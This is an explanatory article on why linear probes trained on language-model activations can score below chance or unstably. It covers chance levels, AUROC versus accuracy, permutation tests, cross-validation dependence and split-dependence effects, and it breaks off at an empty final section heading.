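# Interpreting below-chance and unstable probe results in activation analysis

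## What does a probe measure, and what counts as below chance?

Researchers use probing to study what information a neural network carries in its internal state. They feed the network inputs with a known property, record the numbers it computes along the way, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the property from those numbers. If the probe also succeeds on new inputs, the numbers carry information about the property. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the simplest version, the linear probe, to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio.

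Sometimes a probe does worse on new data than guessing would, or its score swings widely when the researcher changes the prompt, the layer or the random seed. Such results could reveal something about the network, perhaps that it represents the opposite of the truth, or they could come from a bug. Interpreting them requires knowing what the probe computes and what score guessing would get, and the guessing score is less obvious than it seems.

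### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token position. These vectors are called activations, and each one contains 3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. A probe usually reads the vector at one layer and one position.

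In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) give a typical example. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one, and asked four language models whether the answer was medically correct. They recorded the activations at the last token of the question, at every second layer. The label for each example (correct or incorrect) came from the exam's answer key, not from the model's reply. A probe's score therefore measures how well it can predict the researcher's labels from the activations.

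A linear probe turns an activation vector x into a single score:

s = w·x + b

Here w is a vector of weights, one for each number in x, and the intercept b is a constant. The product w·x is the sum of each number times its weight. If s is above zero, the probe assigns the example to the positive class, say "true"; otherwise it assigns it to "false". The weights alone determine how the probe ranks examples, and the intercept only sets the cut-off in that ranking, so the ranking can be right while the cut-off is badly wrong, or the reverse.

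Two ways of choosing w and b are common. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and picks the weights and intercept that minimize

−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + α‖w‖²

over the N training examples, where yᵢ is the label of example i. The first term grows when the probe gives a low probability to the right label. The second is an L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small; α sets its strength. In the version that *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses, the penalty applies to w and leaves the intercept free.

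The other method needs no optimization. It averages the activations of the positive training examples (μ₊) and of the negative ones (μ₋), and uses the difference, w = μ₊ − μ₋, as its weights. Mishra and colleagues put the cut-off halfway between the two averages, so b = −w·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that this direction depends only on the centers of the two classes, while logistic regression uses every training example and can separate the classes better when the centers are a poor guide. In practice, the two methods often perform similarly. In the medical experiment they did about equally well on average, although the difference of means was more robust when the questions switched from textbook prose to the shorthand of clinical notes.

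### Held-out data

Mishra and colleagues trained each textbook probe on 800 examples, far fewer than the thousands of weights in a typical probe. With more weights than examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Its performance on the training data is therefore almost uninformative, so researchers score probes on examples held out from training.

When data are scarce, researchers often use k-fold cross-validation. *Cross-validation*, a guide from the standard machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes the procedure. The researcher divides the examples into k groups of roughly equal size, trains on all but one group, tests on the group left out, and repeats this until each group has been left out once. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each group holds a single example, so a dataset of 100 examples needs 100 fits.

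Closely related examples should stay on the same side of the train-test split. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which looks for signs in a model's activations that its attempt at a problem will pass, uses five folds and keeps all attempts at a problem in the same fold. Mishra and colleagues likewise kept the correct and wrong versions of each question together.

### Accuracy, AUROC and the chance level

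Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly. Flach (2016), in *ROC Analysis*, writes it as

accuracy = pos · tpr + (1 − pos) · (1 − fpr)

where pos is the share of positive examples in the test set, tpr (the true positive rate) is the share of positives that the classifier calls positive, and fpr (the false positive rate) is the share of negatives that it wrongly calls positive.

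The chance level is the score to expect from a predictor with no information about the individual example. Such a predictor predicts "positive" at the same rate q for both classes, so its tpr and fpr both equal q. If half of the examples are positive, its accuracy is 50% for any q. If only 30% are positive, its expected accuracy depends on q. It is 70% if the predictor always predicts "negative", 50% if it picks either class with equal probability, and 30% if it always predicts "positive".

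With unequal classes, "below 50%" and "below the majority-class rate" are different claims. The majority-class rate is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, and it is the higher benchmark. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) probed video-language models for "readiness", meaning whether the frames shown so far contain the evidence needed to answer a question. On one test set a probe scored 67.4%, which is above 50% but below the 80.3% that always answering "not ready" would have scored. Balanced accuracy, the average of tpr and 1 − fpr, avoids the ambiguity because it is 50% for every uninformed predictor.

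AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every positive outranks every negative, and 0 means the reverse. The chance level is 0.5 regardless of the class balance, because each comparison involves one example from each class.

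A probe can score 0.5 even when it has found something. Flach lists several ways a classifier can get this result. It may give every example the same score, or its scores may have similar distributions in the two classes. But it may also rank half of one class at the very top and the other half at the very bottom, so excellent performance on some examples cancels terrible performance on others.

Chance is also 0.5 only if nobody has picked the probe for its test score. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels, which leave no real signal to find, and the average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, close to the expected 0.5. Taking the best layer for each model and writing style raised the averages to between 0.54 and 0.58.

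### A misplaced cut-off or a reversed ranking

Low accuracy can arise in two ways. One is a shift in all the probe's scores. Suppose a test set contains 30 true statements and 70 false ones, which makes 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs of one true and one false statement. If the probe ranks the true statement higher in 1,995 of these pairs, its AUROC is 1,995/2,100 = 0.95. Now suppose the test prompts are formatted slightly differently from the training prompts, and this adds the same amount to every score, enough to lift all 100 above the cut-off. The probe then classifies every statement as true and gets 30% right, but its AUROC is still 0.95 because adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order.

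This is a threshold failure, because the ranking is good but the cut-off is in the wrong place. In an inversion, the ranking is backwards and AUROC falls below 0.5. The table shows how these two failures combine for the same 100 statements. The figures for a cut-off between the classes assume that the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width and that the cut-off is midway between their centers.

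| Ranking | Position of the cut-off | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Between the classes | 88% | 0.95 |
| Correct | Below every score | 30% | 0.95 |
| Reversed | Between the classes | 12% | 0.05 |
| Reversed | Above every score | 70% | 0.05 |

The last row is the easiest to misread. Its accuracy of 70% equals the majority-class rate, so it looks unremarkable, but the probe ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order.

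Ben-Ami and colleagues found a threshold failure almost as severe as the one in the invented example. They trained a readiness probe on one collection of videos and applied it unchanged to another, in which only 13.1% of the 3,913 test windows were "ready". The probe classified 99.3% of them as ready, for an accuracy of 13.8%. Its AUROC was 0.748, so it had kept most of its ability to rank windows by readiness. The best possible cut-off would have given an accuracy of 86.8%, just below the 86.9% from always answering "not ready". With classes this imbalanced, accuracy can't show what the probe has learned. A second probe, which they had trained on a mistaken definition of readiness, did invert the ranking on the same videos, with an AUROC of 0.313.

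The best cut-off can change with writing style even when the subject matter stays the same. For Llama-3-8B, Mishra and colleagues computed the cut-off (on the probability scale from 0 to 1) that best separated correct from incorrect answers in each style. It was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial text. AUROC fell from 0.81 on textbook prose to between 0.68 and 0.73 on the other styles, which is still well above chance.

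Their test sets held equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, which limits how far a bad cut-off can lower accuracy. A probe that puts every example in one class still gets half of them right. To score under 50%, a probe must place more negatives than positives above the cut-off, so the ranking must be wrong at least in that region. An accuracy of 35% on balanced classes is therefore much stronger evidence of a reversed ranking than 35% on a set with 30% positives.

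An inverted probe still carries information about the label. Multiplying every score by −1 reverses the order of every pair except ties, so an AUROC of a becomes 1 − a. The mistaken readiness probe's AUROC would rise from 0.313 to 0.687, while that of a probe with no information would stay near 0.5.

Researchers need to fix the direction of the score before looking at the test labels. Choosing whichever sign works better on the test set guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.5, which makes the comparison with chance meaningless. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which compares probes with a model's own confidence as detectors of errors, sets the direction of its confidence scores so that higher values indicate an error. It then treats any remaining value below 0.5 as non-predictive, which is fair for values close to 0.5 but not for ones reliably far below it. A reliable inversion can also be tiny.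 Ben-Ami and colleagues scored the response trigger of an existing video system against their readiness labels and got an AUROC of 0.484, with a confidence interval from 0.470 to 0.498. The interval excludes chance, but reversing the trigger would yield only 0.516.

### Why a score below chance is puzzling

In *below-chance classification performance*, Rissman (2008) asked a mailing list for researchers who apply classifiers to brain scans how a classifier with two balanced classes could "learn the opposite" of what was in its training data. The same objection came up years later about a probe on a language model with shuffled weights.

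The objection rests on a sound argument that neither of the usual fits can give the negative class the higher average score on its own training data. For the difference of means, the gap between the classes' average scores is w·μ₊ − w·μ₋ = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖², which is a squared length and so is never negative. For logistic regression, if the negatives had the higher average, setting all the weights to zero and readjusting the intercept would reduce both the loss and the penalty, so the fit could not have been the best one.

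If the training set is very large, and an equally large test set is drawn independently from the same population, the averages in both sets will be close to the population's values. A gap that cannot be negative in training therefore cannot be noticeably negative in testing. If the activations hold no information about the label, the weights of a logistic probe shrink toward zero, leaving only the intercept. With 30% true statements, the intercept settles at log(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85, which gives every example a probability of 0.3. The probe then classifies every statement as false and is 70% accurate. A difference-of-means probe with a midway cut-off doesn't account for the class balance, so its accuracy would typically be nearer 50%, but its AUROC would also be about 0.5.

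The argument concerns averages, and a few extreme scores can lift the average of a class whose members mostly rank low. It is not quite a theorem about AUROC, then. But it does make a large inversion surprising, and it shows where to look for the cause, since a below-chance score suggests that at least one of its conditions has failed:

- The test set may be too small, and the low score mere luck. *Cross-validation failure* (2017), a study of brain-imaging data, found about a 5% chance that cross-validated accuracy falls 10 points or more below the true figure.
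- The training and test examples may not be independent. Taking the test examples out of a finite dataset shifts the averages of the remainder the other way; *classification based hypothesis testing* (2016) works through a toy case in which this leaves one of eight examples correctly classified.
- The penalty, the treatment of the intercept or a preprocessing step may tilt a fit that has little real signal to work with.
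- The classes may lie in an arrangement that a small sample misrepresents, so that a classifier fits the training examples well and then gets most new ones wrong.
- The test data may come from a different distribution, in which a feature that accompanied true statements in training now accompanies false ones.

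## Could the low score be luck?

A probe with no information about the labels scores below chance about as often as above it. How far it can fall by luck depends mainly on the number of independent test examples, which is often smaller than the number of rows in the test set.

### The binomial test

Suppose a researcher trains a probe once, scores it on 100 separate and unrelated examples, half of them true, and finds 40 correct answers. If the probe has no information, each answer is right with probability 1/2. The probability of k or fewer correct answers out of n is then

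P(X ≤ k) = (C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For 40 out of 100 this gives 0.028. That is a one-sided p-value, the probability that luck alone produces a score at least this low. A two-sided p-value also counts scores at least as far above chance, here 60 or more, and comes to 0.057. So the same result passes the customary 5% threshold on one test and narrowly misses it on the other.

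If a probe is guessing, the standard deviation of its accuracy on n examples is 0.5/√n, which is 5 percentage points for 100 examples and 1.6 for 1,000. An accuracy of 40% on 20 examples is unremarkable, since guessing gives 40% or lower a quarter of the time, but on 1,000 examples it is more than six standard deviations below chance. The standard deviation of AUROC under guessing is √((P + N + 1)/(12PN)) for P positive and N negative examples with no tied scores. With 50 of each, it is 0.058, so an AUROC of 0.40 has a one-sided p-value of about 0.04.

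The 1/2 in the binomial formula is correct only for balanced classes. With unequal classes, the expected accuracy of an uninformed probe depends on how often it predicts "positive", so an accuracy of 40% may not be below chance.

### The worst of 32 layers

Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and then notice the strangest score. If a model has 32 layers and their scores are independent, the probability that at least one is 40% or lower is 1 − (1 − 0.028)³² ≈ 60%, and the lowest score would average about 40%. A score of 40% is therefore mildly surprising for a layer chosen in advance, but it is about what luck would produce in the worst of 32 layers.

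The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of layers. The worst layer would then need 34 or fewer correct answers for a one-sided p-value below 5%. The correction is too strict when neighboring layers have similar activations, because their scores rise and fall together, so 32 layers give fewer than 32 independent chances of a low score. The probability that at least one layer scores 40% or lower is between 3% and 60%, and the binomial formula can't narrow that range.

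A large search is likely to turn up some extreme scores by chance. In *A predictive ensemble classifier for the gene expression diagnosis of ASD*, researchers looking for a genetic signature of autism shuffled the diagnoses and ran all 42,840 candidate models on the shuffled labels. The median AUROC was 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.65. If 2.5% of the models fell below that interval, about 1,070 scored under 0.42 by chance.

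### Test items that share a template

Now suppose the 100 statements come from 10 templates, such as "The capital of X is Y", with 10 statements each. If the probe tends to get statements from one template right or wrong together, the test set contains less evidence than its size suggests. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. With m items per group, the effective sample size is

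n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the intraclass correlation, here the correlation between being right on one item and being right on another from the same group. The table applies this to an accuracy of 40%. The first four p-values use a bell-curve approximation, and the last is exact.

| Correlation within templates (ρ) | Effective sample size | Standard deviation of accuracy | One-sided p-value for 40% |
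|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5.0 points | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 53 | 6.9 points | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 27 | 9.6 points | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 11.7 points | 0.21 |
| 1 | 10 | 15.8 points | 0.38 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the p-value well above the 5% threshold. The last row can arise if all 10 statements in a template have the same label and the probe responds only to the wording. The probe then gets all 10 right or all 10 wrong, so the test is equivalent to 10 coin flips, one per template.

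Grouping doesn't explain every low score. The inverted readiness probe had an AUROC of 0.313 on Ben-Ami and colleagues' test set of 3,913 video windows. If the windows were independent, that score would be almost 14 standard deviations below chance. If overlap between windows cut the effective sample to a tenth, it would still be more than four standard deviations below.

### Why cross-validation breaks the binomial test

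The binomial test assumes that the answers are independent, but cross-validated answers are not. In 10-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight of their nine folds, so the 10 probes tend to make the same mistakes. Each test example also helps train the other nine probes. In *Statistics for MVPA*, a set of lecture slides on classifying brain scans, Hebart accepts the binomial test for independent test data but rules it out for cross-validation, where the variance of the score is no longer binomial.

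*Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites an experiment by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached 70% accuracy on small datasets of pure noise. They attributed this to small samples approximating randomness poorly. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* disputes this explanation. In its simulations, a single train-test split gave average results at the theoretical chance level for every sample size, and only procedures that pooled training and test data were too optimistic. But a procedure can be right on average and still give extreme results on a single dataset. With 20 independent test examples, a guesser scores 30% or less about 6% of the time.

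Tests that treat the folds as independent are nonetheless standard practice. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 studies from high-impact journals that used cross-validation to compare predictive models. Of these, 204 (97%) ignored the dependence between folds, most often by applying a paired t-test or a Wilcoxon test to the results. The proportion was no lower in journals with stricter policies or in studies that shared their data and code.

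Positive correlation between folds makes a t-test give too many false positives. Suppose the scores from K folds each have variance σ², and every pair of scores has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K, where 1 + (K − 1)ρ is the design effect. But the t-test estimates this variance from the scatter among the folds, which doesn't include anything that moves all the folds together, so on average its estimate is only σ²(1 − ρ)/K. With 10 folds and a correlation of 0.1, the true variance is 2.1 times the average estimate. If the scores follow a bell curve, a test meant to give 5% false positives gives about 15%.

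Zeng and colleagues measured the error by simulation. They took two copies of a dataset, scrambled the same share of the labels independently in each, and trained the same algorithm on both, so the two models had equal expected performance. Across 420 scenarios, the usual tests found a significant difference about 19% of the time after one round of 10-fold cross-validation. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times with new splits raised this to 77%, because the tests treated 300 overlapping results as independent. These simulations compared two models rather than one score with chance, but a t-test of fold scores against 0.5 has the same flaw. With enough repeats, even an average AUROC of 0.49 will look significantly below chance.

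### Permutation tests

A permutation test avoids having to work out the spread in theory. It estimates which scores the whole procedure would produce if the labels had nothing to do with the activations:

1. Run the complete analysis with the real labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels once for the whole dataset, so that each example keeps its new label in every fold.
3. Rerun every step that could depend on the labels, including the choice of layer and penalty, the fitting and the scoring.
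4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999.
5. Count the shuffles that scored as low as the real labels or lower. If there are k of them out of n, the one-sided p-value for a low score is (k + 1)/(n + 1).

Suppose the real AUROC is 0.41, and 30 of the 999 shuffles score 0.41 or less. The one-sided p-value is then 31/1,000 = 0.031. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real labeling as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero.

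Shortcuts in steps 2 and 3 can make the test invalid. Hebart warns against shuffling only the training labels or only the test labels in cross-validation, and against drawing a new shuffle for each fold. All three break the link between training and test labels in the real analysis, where an example has the same label on either side of the split. Skipping the model selection is just as bad. Hebart, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, warn against trying many settings and reporting the one with the best cross-validated accuracy, and the same applies to reporting the worst.

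If the researcher did look at 32 layers, they should record the lowest AUROC across all 32 for each shuffle of the labels, then compare the real minimum with those minima. Shuffling the labels leaves the activations unchanged, so similar layers stay similar and the test needs no Bonferroni correction. *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data*, a methods paper on recordings of brain activity, recommends permutation tests partly because the freedom to choose the test statistic solves the problem of multiple comparisons.

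Permutation tests assume that the shuffled labels are exchangeable, meaning that every shuffle would have been equally likely if the labels were meaningless. Related examples violate this assumption. If each template contains both true and false statements, the researcher should shuffle labels only within templates. If all the statements in a template have the same label, the researcher should swap labels between whole templates. *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses* (Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2018) covers this kind of structure in biological data, where one person may contribute many measurements. A classifier can exploit such groups to score above chance even if the two classes have the same distribution. According to a summary by the neuroscience center BCCN Munich, the bias depends on the number of groups and the intraclass correlation, and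 shuffling whole groups brings false positives back to the intended rate.

Restricted shuffling leaves fewer arrangements. One of Hebart's exercises has eight scanner runs, each with one example per class. Swapping or not swapping the two labels in each run gives 2⁸ = 256 arrangements. Swapping them in every run only renames the classes and gives the same accuracy as the original, so the p-value cannot be smaller than 2/256, or about 0.008.

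A test of this kind can rule out simple guessing without explaining the score, as in a case a reader described in a comment on *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience*, a post by the neuroimaging researcher Etzel. The commenter was using neural responses to classify which of two sounds had been played. Accuracy was around 30% with the real labels and averaged 50% with shuffled ones. Etzel replied that this was "definitely not normal behavior" and suspected mislabeling or a processing error. Etzel suggested classifying sound against silence, which ought to work, and counting the examples of each sound in every fold. The counts matter because unrestricted shuffling can destroy a regular pattern in the real labels, such as an exact balance within folds, that may have lowered the score.

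### Skewed scores in small samples

Luck can produce a lopsided distribution of cross-validated accuracies. In *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) cross-validated linear classifiers on artificial datasets with different numbers of examples and amounts of signal. When there were few examples and the signal was weak, the most common accuracies were above chance, but a tail of results fell considerably below it. They traced this tail to the held-out examples' averages shifting in the opposite direction from the training set's.

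This can happen without shifting the average. Suppose 80% of datasets give an accuracy of 55% and the other 20% give 30%. The mean is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 30 = 50%. Most researchers would see a slight success, and one in five would see what looks like a strong inversion. A symmetric bell curve fitted to these results would make 30% look rarer than it is.

The 2016 paper therefore recommends reporting p-values from randomization tests instead of treating accuracy as a measure of effect size. It also found that an analysis with few folds, such as two, is generally more sensitive than one with more folds, even though its average accuracy is often considerably lower.

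Etzel found the explanation for below-chance scores plausible because, in Etzel's experience, they tend to occur when statistical power is low. Etzel recommends looking for errors, increasing power, and treating such scores as poor performance rather than evidence that the classifier learned the opposite. Etzel was less convinced by the paper's oddly shaped null distributions, since Etzel expects permutation results to be roughly bell-shaped and recommends a different way of shuffling the labels. The exact shape of the tail may therefore depend on how the labels are shuffled, so the published distributions can't replace a permutation test on one's own data.

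Negative scores are also common when researchers predict a quantity instead of a class. In *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies*, effect sizes on held-out data were mostly negative in small samples. For the brain location with the weakest effect, the average stayed below zero at every sample size. Zero is a misleading baseline there because a model fitted to noise predicts new data worse than a constant would.

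### One-sided and two-sided tests

Most significance tests for classifiers check only whether the score is above chance. *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, for example, reran a six-fold cross-validation on 100 shuffles and counted those with an accuracy at least as high as the real one. If the real accuracy had been 5%, every shuffle would probably have matched or beaten it, and the p-value would have been (100 + 1)/(100 + 1) = 1. Such a test can't detect an inversion. A p-value near 1 may mean that the probe ranks almost every pair backwards, and reporting only "not significant" hides this.

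The right test depends on what the researcher wanted to know before seeing the score. If the question is whether activations contain a property, and the training and test examples come from the same source, a one-sided test for high scores is reasonable, and a very low score is a reason to look for errors. If the question is how a frozen probe behaves on a new kind of prompt, the test should be two-sided, because the probe's ranking could plausibly survive or reverse. A one-sided test for low scores is appropriate only if the researcher predicted the reversal, perhaps from an earlier experiment on other data. A researcher who chooses the lower tail after seeing 40 correct out of 100 will report a p-value of 0.028, but would have chosen the upper tail after seeing 60, so the correct p-value is the two-sided one, 0.057.

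When the null distribution is skewed, a score's distance from 0.5 is a poor measure of how unusual the score is. It is safer to calculate a p-value for each tail and double the smaller one.

### Can the true accuracy be below chance?

If a low score isn't luck, it should persist however many times the experiment is repeated. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, argue that this is impossible when training and test conditions are the same. A classifier can use any difference between two conditions, whatever its direction. For example, it can use a brain region's weaker response to faces than to houses just as well as a stronger one. The true accuracy is therefore above chance if there is a difference and equal to chance if there is none. On this argument, scores below chance are only bad estimates of a true value at or above it.

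The best possible classifier can't have a true accuracy below chance, since it could always ignore the activations and guess. But Allefeld and colleagues define true accuracy as the average over endless repetitions of the actual experiment, and note that it may depend on the classifier. Under that definition, true accuracy can be below chance. Suppose a single activation is −1 for nine in ten true statements and +20 for the rest, while for false statements it is +1 for nine in ten and −20 for the rest. The averages are 1.1 and −1.1, so a difference-of-means probe treats positive values as "true". It gets 90% of both classes wrong, and more training data won't help. This can't happen if both classes follow bell curves of the same width.

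The argument also doesn't apply to cross-decoding, in which brain researchers train a classifier on one pair of conditions and test it on another. The first version of the paper said that true accuracies below chance "are possible" in cross-decoding, but the published version says they "may be possible". Testing a truth probe on a new topic or prompt format is the same kind of experiment, so a reliably low score is less puzzling there than in ordinary cross-validation.

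Brain researchers commonly test whether the mean accuracy across their subjects exceeds 50%, and take a significant result to show that the effect is typical of people in general. Allefeld and colleagues point out that if nobody's true accuracy can be below chance, a significant result shows that at least some people have the effect, but not that most do, because the true mean exceeds chance if even one person's accuracy does. They propose estimating the share of people who have the effect, using a permutation test within each subject and the lowest accuracy in the group as the statistic. If nearly everyone has the effect, even the lowest accuracy should be unusually high. Hebart notes that this approach is less sensitive, and that nobody knows how much harm the usual test does in practice.

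Averaging probe results over datasets creates the same ambiguity. A mean AUROC of 0.55 over 20 datasets could come from a weak signal in all of them, or from perfect scores on two and chance performance on the other 18. In transfer tests, true scores may also lie on both sides of chance and cancel out in the average. A probe with an AUROC of 0.8 on half of the datasets and 0.2 on the other half averages 0.5, the same as a probe that has learned nothing.

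Averaging over 50 random seeds reduces the noise from fitting, but not the luck in which statements were chosen, because every seed is scored on the same 100 statements. A t-test over the 50 scores would repeat the error that Zeng and colleagues found with repeated cross-validation.

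## How can splitting a single dataset push a probe below chance?

On some datasets with balanced classes, a probe with no information averages well below the expected 50% accuracy, no matter how many random splits the researcher tries. This happens because every example in the test set is missing from the training set. If the full dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements on a topic, a training set with too many true ones leaves a test set with too few. Because of this negative relation, called split dependence, chance patterns the probe learns from the training data lead to wrong answers on the test data.

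### A truth probe on a shuffled model

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, encountered the problem while studying how language models combine unrelated features. (XOR, or exclusive-or, is true when exactly one of two features is true.) Marks used LLaMA-2-13B, whose activation vectors contain 5,120 numbers. The data were 1,500 statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", and 1,500 versions negated with "not". Marks trained logistic regression probes on 80% of each dataset (2,400 statements in total) and tested them on the remaining 20% (600 statements).

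As a control, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight arrays. This erases what the model learned but keeps the overall statistics of its weights. Each word still affects the activations consistently, because every occurrence of it starts from the same vector. But the model has lost what it learned about geography, so a truth probe should score about 50%, and it scored lower.

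A commenter asked how a properly trained probe could do worse than guessing, much as Rissman had asked about brain scans. Marks replied that the probe had probably picked up on individual words. If most of the training statements containing "India" happen to be true, the probe may learn to call statements about India true. Because Marks had prepared the datasets so that country names would not predict truth overall, most of the "India" statements left for testing must then be false, and the probe would tend to mislabel them.

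Marks concluded that the training and test sets came from the same distribution but were not independent, and added that people split small datasets this way "all the time". Another commenter proposed sampling each set separately from the full dataset, with replacement, taking perhaps 500 training and 100 test statements from each file. Some statements would then appear in both sets, but no probe should score significantly below 50%.

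Marks instead reran the experiment on 10,000 new inputs. Each consisted of random text generated by a LLaMA model, a likely or unlikely next token, the word "true" or "false", and the word "banana" or "shed". The accuracies far below 50% disappeared. This fits the explanation but doesn't rule out others, because the new dataset was larger and contained no negated copies of its inputs. Resampling the original statements would have been a cleaner test.

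### Why the test set leans the other way

The size of the effect follows from counting. Suppose a dataset has N statements, half of them true, and the researcher puts n of them in the training set. If the share of true statements in training is 1/2 + δ, the number of true statements left over is

N/2 − n(1/2 + δ) = (N − n)/2 − nδ

Dividing by the N − n test statements gives a true share of

1/2 − δn/(N − n)

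With an 80/20 split, n/(N − n) is 4, so an excess of 2 percentage points in the training set produces a shortfall of 8 points in the test set. For the same excess, a smaller test set has a larger shortfall. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows that when a single example is held out, the correlation between the average training label and the test label is exactly −1.

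The same arithmetic applies within any balanced group of statements. Take ten statements about India, five true and five false, and suppose that eight go into training and two into testing. There are 45 ways to choose the two test statements:

- In 10 of them, both test statements are true. The training set then has three true and five false ones, so a probe that follows the training majority answers "false" twice and gets both wrong.
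- In another 10, both test statements are false, and the probe again gets both wrong.
- In the other 25, the test set has one of each. The training set is tied, and either answer gets one of the two right.

The average accuracy is (25/45) × 1/2 = 5/18, or about 28%. The probe never gets both statements right.

For a larger group of m statements, the number of true ones among the 0.2m test statements has a standard deviation of about 0.2√m. The average distance from an even balance is about 0.8 times that, or 0.16√m. Each statement by which the test set departs from balance costs the probe one correct answer, so dividing by 0.2m gives an expected accuracy of about

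0.5 − 0.8/√m

| Statements in the group | Average accuracy | Value from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 25% |
| 20 | 33% | 32% |
| 50 | 39% | 39% |
| 100 | 42% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 49% |

Combining many groups doesn't cancel the effect, because the errors all point in the same direction. On a dataset with 100 countries and ten statements about each, accuracy would still average 28%, with a standard deviation of only about 2.5 points if every country is split 8/2. A binomial test would strongly and correctly reject guessing, since the probe has learned real patterns in the training data, but those patterns aren't evidence about the model.

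AUROC also falls, because the probe gives its lowest scores to countries whose training statements were mostly false, and those countries' test statements are mostly true. Across countries, true statements therefore tend to rank below false ones, an inversion that moving the cut-off can't correct.

Real probes don't depend entirely on one word, and any genuine signal counteracts the effect, so it is often too small to notice. In simulations of ordinary cross-validation, *Bootstrap Bias Corrected Cross Validation applied to Super Learning* (2020) found AUROC estimates that were too low, but most of the gap disappeared once the comparison models were trained on equally small datasets. The paper attributes only the small remainder to negatively correlated fluctuations.

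The effect also looks modest for the city statements when a classifier uses only their wording. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained text classifiers on short sequences of words and characters and tested them on random splits. The classifiers scored 46% on the original statements and 45% on the negated ones, with 95% confidence intervals of 40–52% and 39–50%. Both scores are under 50%, as split dependence predicts, but neither is clearly below chance.

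### When a balanced experiment gives 0%

Experimenters often balance a design to keep a nuisance factor from affecting the result, but with cross-validation this can have the opposite effect. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a brain-scanning experiment that has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. The order is counterbalanced, so A comes first in two runs and B comes first in the other two.

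Suppose the brain responds identically to A and B, but the measurement is always 10 on the first trial of a run and 20 on the second:

| Run | Order | Measurement for A | Measurement for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | A, B | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | B, A | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | B, A | 20 | 10 |

Both conditions average 15, so a t-test correctly finds no difference. A researcher then trains a classifier on three runs and tests it on the fourth. With run 4 held out, the training average is 13.3 for A and 16.7 for B, so the classifier learns that low values mean A and high values mean B. In run 4, A has the higher value, so the classifier gets both wrong. The same happens whichever run the researcher holds out, so the accuracy is 0%.

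The rule resembles the one for statements. If A exceeds B by d in the held-out run, and the differences sum to zero over all R runs, the average difference in the training runs is −d/(R − 1). Adding runs shrinks this misleading difference but doesn't correct its sign. Accuracy stays at 0% for any number of runs if there is no noise, and approaches 50% as runs are added if there is. But as Görgen and colleagues point out, extra runs also reduce the spread expected by chance, so the result may remain significant. Adding participants makes the group result more significant, because everyone's data contain the same bias.

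They also reproduced the effect in real scans from 17 people with six runs each. A classifier could tell first trials from second trials, which confirmed that order affected the measurements. They then labeled the trials A and B arbitrarily, with each order occurring in three runs. When they held out one run at a time, accuracies were significantly below chance. When they held out two runs at a time, one in each order, accuracies were neither too high nor too low.

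If participants' reaction times also depend only on trial order, the classifier gets 0% on them as well, but a conventional t-test finds no difference between A and B and so wrongly seems to rule them out as an explanation. The paper therefore recommends running the main analysis itself on such control data.

Choosing the order of each run at random fixes the problem only on average. With four runs, there are 16 possible sequences of orders. Six of them give an accuracy of 0%, eight give 75% and two give 100%, so the mean is 50% even though no experiment gets 50%.

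These figures also show a limit of permutation tests. Swapping the labels within runs produces the same 16 arrangements, and six of them score as low as the real one. The p-value for an accuracy of 0% is therefore 6/16, or about 0.38. The null distribution is still centered on 50%, which makes the real score look strange beside it. A hidden balance of this kind could explain the puzzling sound-classification result that Etzel's reader described.

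### Averages that flip between training and test data

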